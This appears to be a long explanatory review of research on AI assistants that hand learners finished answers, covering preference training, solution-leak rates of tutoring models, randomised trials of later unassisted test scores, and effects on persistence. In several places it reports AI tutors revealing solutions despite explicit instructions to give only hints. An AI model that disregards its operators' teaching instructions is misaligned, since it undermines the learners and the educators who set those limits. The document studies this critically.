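# When AI assistants give learners the answer: cheating, over-reliance, lost motivation and how to design help that teaches

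## Why assistants give answers, and why learners may need something else

General-purpose AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are programs that respond to requests in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model, which a company first trains to predict the next word in a huge collection of text and then trains further to be useful in conversation. The same product drafts a letter for an accountant and helps a fourteen-year-old with homework. The accountant needs the finished letter, but the teacher already has the answers to the homework and set it so that the pupil would learn to produce them. Answer-giving, which here means an assistant stating the solution to a task that the learner was meant to work out, may therefore keep the pupil from learning.

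A school problem might ask what a bus journey costs if the bus travels at 54 km/h for 3 hours and then at 41 km/h for 2 hours, and the fare is 7 cents per kilometre. The first stretch is 54 × 3 = 162 km and the second is 41 × 2 = 82 km. Together they make 244 km, so the journey costs 244 × 7 = 1,708 cents.

A pupil who pastes this problem into an assistant will usually get those steps back, correct and neatly set out, with the answer of 1,708 cents at the end. That leaves the pupil nothing to work out. The assistant could instead ask how far the bus goes in the first three hours, which would show only that the journey can be split into parts and leave nearly all the work to the pupil.

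### How training rewards the complete reply

Assistants give full solutions partly because of a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how a company starts with a model that can follow users' questions, then collects human preferences, typically by showing people two replies to the same request and asking which is better. The company uses these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which reply people will prefer. The reward model usually gives each reply a score r, and the predicted chance that a person prefers reply A to reply B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Finally, the company adjusts the assistant so that its replies earn higher scores. The scores can reflect only how people react to a reply when they read it.

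Suppose such a rater compares the two bus replies. One is correct, finished and easy to check, while the other contains no answer. A rater who does not know that a pupil is asking has every reason to pick the full solution. The rater cannot see whether the pupil can later work out a train fare, so the labels do not record it.

Several papers that aren't about schoolwork make the same general point. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) describes the standard method as quick comparisons, disconnected from what happens when someone later acts on the reply. *CollabLLM* (2025) argues that rewarding only the next turn limits how far a model can serve a person's longer-term aims. *Position* (2026), which is about users' well-being, adds that product incentives push in the same direction. A newer kind of training, on problems whose answers a computer can check, does little to counter this because it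 rewards a model for reaching the correct answer itself, not for helping someone else reach it.

Much of the support for this explanation is indirect. *CSTutorBench* (2026), a test of small models as programming tutors, found that gpt-oss:20b scored 6% on giving a hint instead of the solution, despite explicit instructions to withhold answers. The paper names preference training as a likely cause but does not measure its effect.

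Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) come closest to an experiment in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*. They trained a small model as a maths tutor on conversations with a simulated student, and scored each conversation as a whole. The reward was the share of correct answers the student gave afterwards, minus a penalty λ if judge models found that the tutor had leaked the solution or helped badly. With λ at zero, the trained tutor gave away the solution in 89.5% of test conversations, up from 29.3% before training. With λ at 1.5, the rate was 5.4%. The student's improvement was also smaller, at 21.2 percentage points instead of 36.2, but some of the larger gain may be copying, because a simulated student that has just been given the answer can repeat it.

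So assistants give answers when training rewards them for it, and judging whole conversations doesn't fix this if the only criterion is whether the student ends up with the right number. Preference training doesn't always have this effect, and much depends on what the company asks its raters to judge. Petukhova, Nguyen and Kochmar (2026) note in *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* that LearnLM, Google's family of tutoring models, also learned from human preferences, which its developers used to make it follow teaching instructions. In the test by Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues, one LearnLM version leaked the solution in 0.9% of conversations, though its simulated students improved by only 4.3 points.

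### From ChatGPT in 2023 to the current models

The best-known early figure for how often an assistant gives away the answer comes from *MathDial* (Macina, Daheim and colleagues, 2023), which collected about 3,000 conversations in which human teachers tutored a language model playing a confused pupil. When ChatGPT was told to act as the teacher for comparison, it disclosed the solution 66% of the time and gave incorrect feedback 59% of the time.

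The 66% comes from experts' ratings of single replies, with 50 replies per rater, and is not a share of tutoring conversations. When the same researchers ran whole conversations with a simulated pupil, ChatGPT gave the final answer before the pupil had reached it in 16% of them within five turns and in 32% within ten. Human teachers did so in 4% within ten turns. Although the teachers gave away the answer less often, their simulated pupils reached it more often in this setting, in 82% of conversations compared with 53% for ChatGPT's.

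Later models do better on some tests, though the tests differ too much to form a trend. In the 2025 comparison by Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues, GPT-4o leaked the solution in 35.2% of conversations and DeepSeek V3 in 46.6%. Greater ability did not prevent leaks. Within one family of Qwen models, the version with 72 billion parameters leaked about twice as often as the one with 7 billion. *MisconceptDialogue* (2026) reports much lower rates for two small commercial models, 8.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.1% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* (2026) followed real students using an AI tutor on a cybersecurity course. The tutor was instructed to guide by questions, but it gave the solution in 14.5% of the conversations examined. The researchers think this rate is slightly too high, because students who receive a solution tend to stop there.

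The most recent evidence suggests that assistants can give away too much even without stating the answer. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) had 20 assistants, among them GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, tutor simulated students on 205 maths problems. Some students wanted a hint first so that they could try the next step, and others wanted a demonstration first. A judge model scored how well the tutor respected that wish, not how often it leaked the answer. Demonstrations averaged 86.6 out of 100 and hints 75.3, and all 20 assistants did better on demonstrations. In one conversation, a student who had asked for a hint received the complete setup and had only to evaluate it. For the bus problem, that would mean giving the pupil (54 × 3 + 41 × 2) × 7, which leaves out the answer, 1,708, but gives away almost everything worth learning. *SIT-Eval* (Mussabayev, Zavertyaev and colleagues,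 2026) found a related weakness in eight models acting as tutors, including GPT-5. All of them struggled most with clarifying ambiguity and with Socratic questioning, which means leading a student by questions.

Most of these systems had instructions to teach, but a pupil who opens an ordinary chat window has given none. *Generative AI alone may not be enough* (2025) reports that the developers of a tool for learning mathematical proof at first told their GPT-4o chatbot only to stick to mathematics. It often gave answers outright until they told it not to.

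### Finishing the task and learning from it

When a pupil reads a solution and seems to understand it, it is hard to tell whether they have learned, because assisted performance and learning look alike while the assistant is open. Assisted performance is how well a learner does with the assistant available. Learning shows up in an unassisted test, which the learner takes later without the assistant.

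AI help can improve learners' performance during practice but worsen it once the help is gone. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave online participants a series of fraction problems. Half had GPT-5 in a sidebar, and it had been given the solutions. In the second experiment, which included 585 people in its analysis, the assisted group did better during practice. The researchers then removed the sidebar and set three more problems, of which that group solved 71%, compared with 77% for those who had practised alone. The gap is small, but it appeared after about a quarter of an hour, and a trial in Turkish schools found the same reversal in pupils who had practised maths with GPT-4.

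A reasonable explanation is what psychologists call the testing effect. Recalling something from memory makes it easier to recall later than rereading it does. A pupil who has to find the first distance must recall that distance is speed times time, while one who reads "54 × 3 = 162" only has to recognise that it looks right.

Pupils who attempt the problem also have to make choices that a finished solution hides. For example, a pupil might average the two speeds to get 47.5 km/h, then multiply by five hours. That gives 237.5 km instead of 244 km, because the bus spends longer at the higher speed. Finding out why this method fails corrects the pupil's false idea about averages. A pupil who only reads the model solution may agree with every line and still keep the false idea, because nothing exposed it.

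Learners also seem to benefit from explaining their reasoning. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 64 studies in which prompts to self-explain brought moderate gains. In the paper's own studies, adults solved a Connect Four or Othello puzzle with an assistant and then similar ones without it. People who thought aloud in the chat tended to do better later (a correlation of +0.36), and people who asked directly for the solution tended to do worse (−0.22). These correlations don't show that either behavior affected later performance, because people who were going to do well anyway may simply talk to an assistant differently.

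Still, withholding the answer does not always help. Learners cannot recall a rule they have never encountered, and a pupil who is thoroughly stuck is not practising anything, so good teachers sometimes reveal answers. The teachers in *MathDial* judged that they had cleared up the pupil's confusion in almost 89% of conversations, mostly through scaffolding (temporary support that lets a learner do a step they could not yet do alone). In around 14% of conversations, they did so by revealing most of the answer.

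### Two ways of asking for help

The help a learner gets also depends on what they ask for. Researchers who study help-seeking distinguish two kinds of request, which *LLM Chatbots in High School Programming* (2025) defines. In instrumental help-seeking, the student asks for just enough to get past an obstacle and carry on alone. In executive help-seeking, the student asks somebody else to complete the task. "Do I add the speeds or the distances?" is instrumental, and "What's the fare?" is executive.

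The wording of a request alone doesn't show whether answering it would get in the way of learning. "What is 54 × 3?" is a harmless calculation in a lesson about speed and distance, but if the lesson is about multiplication, answering it does the exercise for the pupil. A pupil who asks for the whole solution, studies it and then tries a new problem is arguably using it as a worked example.

How often people ask for answers rather than help with learning seems to depend heavily on the setting. Among the assisted participants in the second experiment by Liu and colleagues, 61% said they had mainly used the assistant to get answers and 27% said they had used it for hints or clarification. *Regulating the AI Tutor* (2026) found nearly the reverse among adolescents working with an AI tutor. On average, 75.1% of a student's requests were instrumental and 24.9% executive, in a provisional coding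 by AI. The adolescents had just picked learning goals for the session, while the adults in Liu and colleagues' experiment were earning a flat payment that did not depend on how many problems they got right, so a difference in their requests was to be expected.

Even learners who intend to do the work themselves may get too much help. The hint-first students in *PersonaChatBench* asked for instrumental help but often got more than they had asked for. This is one reason designers of tutoring software build hint sequences, which release help in steps, instead of setting the amount reply by reply.

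### Three harms that people run together

Complaints about pupils and AI tend to mix three problems. The first is academic dishonesty, which means presenting work as one's own, or using help, when the rules for that piece of work forbid it. The second is over-reliance, which means using an assistant so much, or in such a way, that one's own skill declines or fails to develop. The third is lost incentive, which means having less reason to try. These problems often occur together, but each can occur alone.

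Suppose a pupil can already do the bus problem easily, but the teacher has banned assistants for this homework. The pupil is busy that evening, so copies 1,708 cents from ChatGPT and hands it in, then solves a similar problem unaided in Friday's test and keeps working hard for the exam. The pupil has cheated, but has not become over-reliant or lost motivation. Of these three problems, cheating is the only one a school can abolish by changing a rule. If the teacher permits assistants for all homework, copying the answer is no longer cheating, but a classmate who couldn't work out the fare before still can't do it.

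Learners can over-rely on an assistant without breaking any rule. Imagine a retired man who takes up school mathematics for pleasure. Nobody marks his work, and every evening he reads an assistant's solutions with real interest. After a month he cannot do the bus problem on his own. *Learning by Chatting?* (Mittal, Blodgett and Liao, 2026) reports something comparable from a field experiment in which people spent eight days learning informally, some by asking ChatGPT and some by searching Google. The ChatGPT group learned less on average, especially where the learning called for critical thought. The parallel is loose because these people were looking for information, not solutions to exercises, but they also had no homework rules to break.

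Learners can lose the incentive to learn without using an assistant themselves. A pupil might see an older brother's phone solve the bus problem in a second, conclude that nobody will ever pay a person to do this, and stop trying in class, without ever cheating or using the app for schoolwork. Better cheating detection would not help this pupil. Neither would a tutor that prompts for the first distance instead of giving the fare, because the pupil no longer sees why the distance is worth finding.

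## What practice with ready answers does to later test results

Comparing the marks of pupils who use an assistant with the marks of pupils who don't is an unreliable way to measure how ready answers affect learning, because the two groups probably differed beforehand. If the pupils who can't do the bus problem are the most likely to paste it into ChatGPT, their low marks will look like harm from ChatGPT. If the keenest pupils are the first to try new software, the comparison will make ChatGPT look better for learning than it is.

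A randomised trial avoids this problem. Researchers randomly choose which learners get the assistant, let everyone practise, then give both groups the same test without it. Because the groups differed only by chance at the start, a gap in scores too large to be luck must come from access to the assistant.

Researchers often express the gap in standard deviations (SD), which lets them compare tests of different difficulty. They subtract the control group's average from the average of the group with access, then divide by the SD, a measure of how spread out the scores are. An effect of −0.2 SD would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 42nd percentile.

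Most such trials measure the effect of having access to an assistant, which differs somewhat from the effect of being given answers. Some people with access never open the assistant, and others only ask it to explain a term. To isolate the effect of being given answers, researchers would have to give everyone an assistant and randomly assign whether it states the answer.

### A trial in Turkish classrooms

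The best-known estimate comes from a study of nearly 1,000 high-school pupils in Turkey. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of practising maths. One group used a plain chat window running GPT-4, much like ChatGPT. A second used a guarded tutor, the same model with instructions to give hints instead of the answer. The control group had only the textbook and their notes.

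Christensen and Donohue (2024) set out the design and main figures in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* because they rebuilt the trial as a simulation. The school had already placed its pupils in classes at random, so the researchers could assign 50 whole classes to the three groups. They left out honours classes, where placement was not random. In each of the four 90-minute sessions, the teacher went over a topic, the pupils practised with whatever their group allowed, and then they sat an exam with no assistant, book or notes.

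| Group | Practice grade (out of 100) | Compared with control | Unassisted exam grade (out of 100) | Compared with control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 28.4 | | 32.1 | |
| Plain chat | 42.1 | +48% | 26.7 | −17% |
| Guarded tutor | 64.5 | +127% | 31.7 | −1% |

Each AI group's grade is the control group's average plus the estimated effect of that group's tool. Every percentage is relative to that average, so the 17% loss is 17% of 32.1, or 5.4 marks out of 100, not 17 marks. This is an effect of about −0.19 standard deviations.

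The 17% estimate is also imprecise. Its standard error is 2.2 marks, so the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 1 mark to a loss of about 10. The trial is good evidence that the plain chat did harm in these classes, but much weaker evidence of how much.

The guarded tutor more than doubled practice grades, but its pupils did about as well in the exam as pupils who had practised from the textbook. It prevented nearly all the harm but produced no detectable gain in exam results. A buyer who saw only the practice grades would have ranked the textbook group last by a wide margin.

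Withholding the answer may not be the only reason the guarded tutor protected these pupils, because the two tools also differed in other ways. The guarded tutor's instructions contained the correct solution to each problem, along with guidance from teachers. The plain chat had to solve the problems itself and sometimes got them wrong. Pupils could therefore have lost marks by learning a mistake or by copying instead of thinking, and the guarded tutor reduced both risks. The chat logs suggest that copying played a part. In an early version of the paper, Bastani and colleagues report that pupils often asked the plain chat for solutions and copied them, while pupils with the guarded tutor more often asked for help or tried an answer themselves. Today's models make far fewer mistakes in school maths, which should remove most of the risk of learning a mistake but also makes copied answers more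 likely to be right.

The pupils who copied did not think they had learned any less, so a school would not have found the problem by asking them how the sessions went.

Each exam came straight after practice, so the trial measured what pupils could do within the same session. It did not measure what they remembered a week later, when the gap might have widened, or narrowed as everyone forgot.

### Losses at work and after six weeks

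Ready answers can lower experienced adults' test results too. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers learn Trio, a library of ready-made Python code for running several jobs at once. More than half had been coding for at least seven years. They had to write a timer that printed every passing second while other functions ran, then retrieve records when some might be missing. Half the programmers had an assistant running GPT-4o, which could write complete, correct code for both tasks, and the researchers told everyone to finish as fast as they could. Afterwards everyone took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on finding errors, reading code and explaining concepts.

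The programmers with the assistant scored 17% lower, a gap of 0.74 SD. This 17% is not comparable with the Turkish one. Shen and Tamkin seem to mean percentage points, since The Decoder's *AI coding tools hurt learning unless you ask why, Anthropic study finds* gives the two groups' averages as around 50% and 65%. If so, the programmers lost about three times as many marks out of 100 as the Turkish pupils did.

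On average, the assistant did not make people significantly faster, partly because some spent more than 30% of the available time writing questions to it. Shen and Tamkin think the control group learned more because its members ran into errors and had to fix them. The experiment was small, though, and being told to hurry may have encouraged people to take the code and move on.

*ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch* (Barcaui, 2025) reports the trial with the longest delay before testing. Barcaui randomly assigned 120 business undergraduates in Brazil to study with ChatGPT or without any AI. They had two weeks to research a topic in artificial intelligence and prepare a ten-minute talk. About 45 days later, 85 of them took a surprise 20-question test. The ChatGPT group got 57.5% right and the others 68.5%, a difference of 0.68 SD.

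Several details make this result harder to interpret. Nearly a third of the students never took the test, although the losses were about equal in the two groups. Barcaui did not check whether the control group had avoided AI, and most of them were frequent users of it. Any cheating would probably have made the gap look smaller. Each student presented one topic, but the test drew evenly on all of them, so it partly measured what students had learned from other material and from classmates' talks. Since nobody took a test straight after the talks, the results can't show whether the ChatGPT group forgot faster or had learned less in the first place. The paper's forgetting curves assume that both groups started at 100%.

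The ChatGPT group also reported studying for less time, 3.2 hours against 5.8. When Barcaui adjusted for this, the gap in test scores shrank from 11 percentage points to 6.5. Barcaui takes the remaining gap as a sign that ChatGPT also made the studying shallower. That may be right, but adjusting for hours is less reliable than randomising them, because ChatGPT changed how long people studied. The students who still studied for long hours with ChatGPT may have differed from the others in ways that affected their scores.

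If ChatGPT only leads students to stop early, a teacher could require more work, but extra hours are a poor remedy if students learn less from each hour with it.

### Students who learned more with a chatbot

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) found that students who could use AI while studying scored higher on a test afterwards than students who couldn't. The 211 undergraduates, at Middlebury College in the United States, all had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words on the topic. The researchers randomly chose who could use AI, which in practice nearly always meant ordinary ChatGPT. The others could use Google, Wikipedia and the college library. Everyone then took a short multiple-choice test without help.

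The control group averaged 56.3%, and students with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher, a gain of 0.28 SD. About a week later, the researchers brought both groups back for an unannounced second test. The control group averaged 50.0%, and the AI group still scored 3.9 points higher, or 0.21 SD. Both groups also wrote a new essay without AI or other resources, and graders rated the AI group's essays 0.24 SD higher.

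The evidence for a lasting gain is only suggestive. If access made no difference, a gap as large as the one on the later test would still turn up about 7% of the time (p = 0.068), and the essay result is similarly uncertain. The immediate result is statistically stronger, but students in the AI group broke the rules more often during that test, whereas nobody broke them in the second session. When Contractor and Reyes left out everyone who admitted breaking the rules, the immediate gain fell from 0.28 to 0.15 SD.

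These figures measure the effect of being allowed to use AI, and about a third of the students who were allowed to never opened the ChatGPT account the researchers had set up. The estimated gain was larger for students who used it because they were allowed to, at 0.41 SD on the first test.

Several differences may explain why these students gained when others lost. One is time. In Brazil, the ChatGPT group reported far fewer hours of study, whereas Middlebury students with access to AI spent about as long on average as those without, though they too could finish early. The task may also matter. ChatGPT could write the essay, but the multiple-choice test covered facts and mechanisms, and a student who spent less effort on drafting had more left for reading. Students with access shifted about 5 percentage points of their time away from writing, mostly towards reading and searching. In Turkey,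 the exam required pupils to carry out the same kind of steps that the chatbot had just carried out for them. The Middlebury students also knew that a test was coming and that correct answers would earn them lottery tickets, while Shen and Tamkin's programmers were told to be quick. No trial has varied these factors one at a time, so we can only guess at their relative importance.

Anand and Idan (2026) also found a positive result, according to a November 2026 Stanford University review by Walker, Fesler and colleagues. In the trial, 179 undergraduates at a US university, mostly engineers, spent three days studying machine learning and language models, some with ChatGPT and some with other resources. The ChatGPT group scored higher on an assessment without AI. Some novices in that group also received a map of the concepts and a suggested order of study, which brought a marginal further benefit.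 Students who were already good at writing prompts and at filtering and checking the replies gained the most. Grades and prior knowledge of the subject made no clear difference to the gain, which gives some reason to doubt that only strong students can benefit from a chatbot.

Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, also found gains among 334 university students preparing for an exam on which they were paid for good results. Some had only a textbook, some had an AI tutor from the start, and some could open the tutor only after reading on their own. *Allowing Generative AI in Class*, a semester-long comparison of two course sections, found no detectable effect of permitting AI on proctored exam scores. However, the sections had only 29 and 28 students, so the study could reliably detect only a very large difference, roughly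 three quarters of an SD.

| Trial | Access to AI during practice | When the unassisted test came | Effect on score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Plain chat, school maths | Same session | −0.19 SD |
| Bastani and colleagues | Guarded tutor, school maths | Same session | −0.01 SD |
| Shen and Tamkin | Coding assistant | Straight after the task | −0.74 SD |
| Barcaui | ChatGPT, preparing a talk | About 45 days later | −0.68 SD |
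| Contractor and Reyes | ChatGPT, reading and an essay | Same session | +0.28 SD |
| Contractor and Reyes | ChatGPT, reading and an essay | About a week later | +0.21 SD |

The famous negative results are not typical of the experiments as a whole. Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 other studies and found an average gain of 0.19 SD, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.29. But some of these studies tested plain chatbots and others tested purpose-built tutors, and the comparison was sometimes with no special help and sometimes with another form of help. The result suggests that AI can help people learn, but it is weak evidence about how an ordinary chatbot affects a fourteen-year-old doing maths homework.

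Like the Turkish pupils, who were poor at noticing losses, students are poor at predicting how much AI would help them. Contractor and Reyes asked the Middlebury control group how much AI would have raised their scores on the later test. The students guessed 25.5 percentage points on average, more than six times the measured effect.

### Does it matter whether students ask for explanations or finished work?

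Walker and colleagues suggest that these results may differ because students used AI in different ways. Some asked it to explain the material, and others had it produce the work. If the effects of these two uses balanced out, a trial would find no average effect even though nearly every student in it had gained or lost.

The Middlebury chat logs fit this idea. A research assistant read each conversation and found that 61% of AI users worked with the assistant, mainly by asking for explanations, 9% had it do the work for them, and 27% did both. All three groups scored above the control group on the first test. A week later, the students who had asked for explanations were still 0.24 SD ahead of the control group, while those who had handed over the work were 0.24 SD behind. The reversal was sharper in their essays, which graders rated 1.50 SD above the control group's when ChatGPT could help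 and 0.14 SD below a week later when it couldn't.

But the lottery at Middlebury decided only who could use AI, and students chose how to use it. A student who hands over an essay may be tired, uninterested in carbon capture or weak at writing, and might have done badly on the later test even without AI. The fair comparison would be with control students who would have handed over their essays if allowed, and nobody knows who they are. The groups are also tiny. If about half the 211 students had access, 9% of the users is about six people, and their lower scores on the later test could easily be due to chance (p = 0.54). Contractor and Reyes call this evidence descriptive.

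Shen and Tamkin's screen recordings have the same limitation. The researchers sorted the programmers who had AI into six patterns of use, with about four people in a typical pattern. Programmers who delegated the whole task averaged 39% on the quiz, those who gradually came to rely on the assistant more averaged 35%, and those who kept asking it to fix their errors averaged 24%. The last group was also the slowest, at 31 minutes. People who asked only about concepts scored 65%, and people who asked for both code and an explanation scored 68%.

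Programmers who had the assistant generate the code and then worked to understand it scored highest, at 86%. They received a ready answer, as the delegators did. If that result held up in a larger group, seeing the answer would be less of a danger than having no reason to keep thinking afterwards.

Trials that randomly steer people towards one kind of use are stronger evidence. Contractor and Reyes found six in which everyone had the same AI tool and a randomly chosen group was encouraged to learn with it. In four of them, this encouragement raised later scores. The gains were 0.18 SD for the guarded tutor in Turkey, compared with the plain chat, 0.22 SD for written guidance on how to use AI, 0.13 to 0.14 SD for required note-taking, and 0.78 SD for a structured sequence of prompts. In a fifth trial, students learned no more from a scaffolded tutor than from ChatGPT.

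The sixth trial is harder to explain with the theory. Written guidance reduced how often students pasted questions into the assistant, the behaviour that supposedly harms learning, but their exam scores did not rise. Perhaps the reduction was too small to matter, or perhaps pasting was not what kept their scores down. The four successful trials don't settle whether the theory is right either, because each intervention changed several things at once. Note-taking, for instance, may help people learn regardless of what they ask an assistant.

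In an experiment by Cao and colleagues (2026), which Walker and colleagues include in their review, students who got the answer with an explanation straight away outscored students who got hints first. Overall, the evidence makes it reasonable to encourage students to ask for explanations, but it does not show that a school could recover the whole loss by stopping them from asking for anything else.

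### What the Stanford review adds

Walker and colleagues searched a collection of 1,686 papers on AI in education for studies that could show cause and effect. They found 52, up from 20 in their previous review eight months earlier. Of these, 42 tested tools that students use. Most were randomised trials, and the rest relied on natural comparisons, such as a change that reached some students and not others. A language model first sorted the new papers, and at least two researchers then reviewed each one the team kept. Most papers in the collection are preprints, so some figures may change in later versions.

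Broadly, the review finds that AI looks more promising when students use it to understand material than to produce work, although neither use consistently helps or harms. Several kinds of tool, from ordinary chatbots to tutors that teach by asking questions, brought immediate gains. Other tutors and hint systems did no better than printed material or ordinary online practice. Tools built for education did not always beat general-purpose chatbots.

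The studies agree more clearly that students often enjoy working with AI, or find it less effort, whether or not they learn more. German student teachers, for example, preferred a chatbot to Excel for analysing physics data but learned about the same amount with either. So a school cannot judge whether to buy an AI tutor from a pilot that asks pupils only whether they liked it.

Very little of this evidence comes from American schools. The earlier review had no studies of students using AI in US schools below college level. The new one adds five, including one that used data from an online maths platform to examine whether pupils bypass problems they can easily paste into a chatbot. Some of the five are small. In one, 58 high-school students learned neuroscience from either an interactive AI version of a textbook or a plain digital one, and those with the AI version did better. Most of the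 other evidence concerns university students, who have chosen to study and can usually read an explanation without much help. A school that relies on it for twelve-year-olds is extrapolating a long way. Larger trials continue to take place in universities. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), published in the same month as the review, reports a benefit from AI that instructors had designed, which differs from the chatbots most students use.

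The trials are also short. Researchers in the United States who checked whether gains lasted mostly did so three days to a week later, and Walker and colleagues conclude that nobody yet knows whether AI produces long-term gains.

The best available evidence on longer periods comes from a non-randomised study. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students over 30 months. They compared changes in students' scores after they took up AI with changes over the same period among students who had not yet done so. Homework scores rose by 18% and homework took 30% less time, but scores in monthly closed-book exams fell by 20% within six months. Contractor and Reyes note that the loss was concentrated among the students who finished their homework fastest, and that AI users who spent as long on homework as non-users scored the same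 as them.

This method removes the effect of any fixed difference between students, such as one always having been better at maths. It cannot rule out that some students took up AI just as they were losing interest in school, in which case their marks might have fallen anyway. If the estimates are right, the short trials miss much of the damage, because the full loss appeared only after about two years. Scores in the high-stakes entrance exams fell by 18% and 24%.

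## Whether easy answers weaken effort and the incentive to learn

Ready answers could also harm learning indirectly, by making people less willing to work on the next problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pupil values a good grade on her maths homework at 6 and the skill at 3, and that the effort of doing it properly counts as 5 against them. Without an assistant, she gets neither the grade nor the skill unless she works, so she works, because 9 outweighs 5. With an assistant, she can get the grade by copying. Working would then add only the skill, and 3 doesn't outweigh 5, so she copies.

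People make three separate claims about AI and motivation, and each concerns a different number in this example. If learners give up sooner after using an assistant, the effort now feels greater than 5. If they practise less because they can get credit without it, the 6 for credit is no longer a reason to practise. If they see less point in learning a skill that AI has, the 3 for having the skill is now lower.

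### Do people give up sooner after using an assistant?

The best evidence on giving up comes from Liu and colleagues, who ran three experiments with 1,222 adults in all. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems. The researchers gave one group GPT-5, then removed it without warning before the last three problems. Everyone could skip problems without penalty, so the researchers used skipping to measure persistence.

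On the last three problems, people who no longer had the assistant solved 57% and skipped 20%, compared with 74% solved and 11% skipped among people who had worked alone throughout.

This comparison has a serious flaw. To remove people who could not do basic fractions, the researchers dropped anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. But people in the AI group who could not do fractions could still pass by copying the AI's answers. The analysis therefore kept 185 of the 191 people in the AI group but only 120 of the 163 in the control group, which lost its weakest members. In the worst case, this explains the whole gap. If the 43 people dropped from the control group would have solved none of the last three problems, including them would lower the group's average from 74% to about 54%.

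The second experiment fixed this problem. Everyone first did three easy fractions alone, and the researchers used those results and an attention check to decide whom to drop. The two groups then lost similar shares, 11.7% and 12.9%. Losing a sidebar might itself be distracting, so the control group also got one, which showed solutions they had already seen and disappeared before the test. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points in the first experiment to 6 in the second. The AI group skipped problems slightly more often, but chance could easily produce a difference that small (p = 0.24). The more careful experiment therefore confirms that people who had used the assistant did worse once it was removed, but it is unclear whether they gave up sooner.

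| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone (AI group / control) | Skipped (AI group / control) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| 2. Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| 3. Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The third experiment used reading passages from practice material for the SAT, an American college entrance exam. People answered five questions with or without GPT-5, then everyone answered three more without it. This time the AI group clearly skipped more. The researchers counted any answer given within five seconds as a skip, since nobody could have read the passage by then. The percentages amount to only about 20 skipped questions in the AI group and two or three in the other.

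Even if the difference in skipping is real, people may not have become less willing to try. Someone who has practised less will find the next problem harder, and so has more reason to skip it. The extra skips also explain at most about half of the gap in solved problems in each experiment, and that assumes people would have got every one of those problems right. The rest of the gap comes from people who tried and failed.

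Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why persistence might fall. Quick answers may change how long people think a problem should take, so that ordinary work feels slow. And people who never struggle alone may not find out what they can do. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiments tested neither.

In the second experiment, people who said they had mainly got answers from the assistant later solved 65% of the test problems and skipped 13%. Those who said they had asked for hints or clarification solved 76% and skipped 5%. As at Middlebury, people had chosen how to use AI, so the gap does not show that asking for hints caused the better results. The groups had done about equally well on the pretest, but its three easy fraction problems were a poor measure of motivation.

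People who had the assistant but never used it solved 89% of the test problems, 12 points more than the control group, although both groups had practised without AI. The assistant can't have taught them anything, so they were probably abler or keener to begin with. People who chose hints may also have differed from the others from the start.

The test came immediately after the assistant was removed, so these experiments can't show whether any reluctance lasts until the next day or builds up over a school year.

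### Less practice when students can copy the answer

There is also evidence from ordinary coursework, on a much larger scale, that students practise less. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) studied ALEKS, an online maths platform that more than four million students use each year. They used 3.2 million records of students working on problems between 2015 and 2025, from fifth grade (ages 10 to 11) to college algebra.

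The researchers compared how long students took on two kinds of problem before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. A word problem, like the one about the bus fare, is all text, so a student can paste it into a chatbot and copy the number back within seconds. A graph problem on ALEKS is much harder to hand over, because the student has to read a plot and then move things around with the platform's own tools. Anything that affects maths study in general, such as the pandemic, a change of syllabus or a weaker year group, should change the times for both kinds. If students get faster only on the word problems, copying is a likely reason.

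Before ChatGPT, students had if anything been getting slightly slower at word problems relative to graph problems. Afterwards they got faster in every quarter. By the eleventh quarter, time on word problems had fallen by 31% in high school and 27% in college, while time on graph problems stayed about the same. FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI* reports that students spent roughly four minutes per word problem before and less than three after. Middle-school students sped up by only 9%, and fifth-graders showed no detectable change, which fits the idea that older students do more of their work unsupervised.

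The researchers checked whether students had simply become quicker at word problems, perhaps because AI had taught them well. They used 12.2 million response times from ALEKS, a test that places new college students in maths courses. Time on word problems fell by 11.6% relative to graph problems when nobody supervised the test, but did not fall under supervision.

A further analysis measured whether students answered correctly when they retook the placement test after a period of practice. ALEKS normally picks questions to suit the student, which would distort the comparison, so the analysis used only the one question in 30 that the software assigns at random. The odds of a correct answer to a word problem, relative to graph problems, fell by about 25% when students were supervised and rose by 85% when they were not.

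A 25% fall in the odds is smaller than it sounds. For a student who gets 80% of questions right, it lowers the odds from 4:1 to 3:1, or 75% right. FutureEd describes the result as a fall from about 80% to about 60%, but that would cut the odds by more than 60%, so it cannot be the same estimate. The 25% figure is also uncertain because it is based on 6,698 answers, and its 95% confidence interval runs from a 2% to a 44% fall in the odds.

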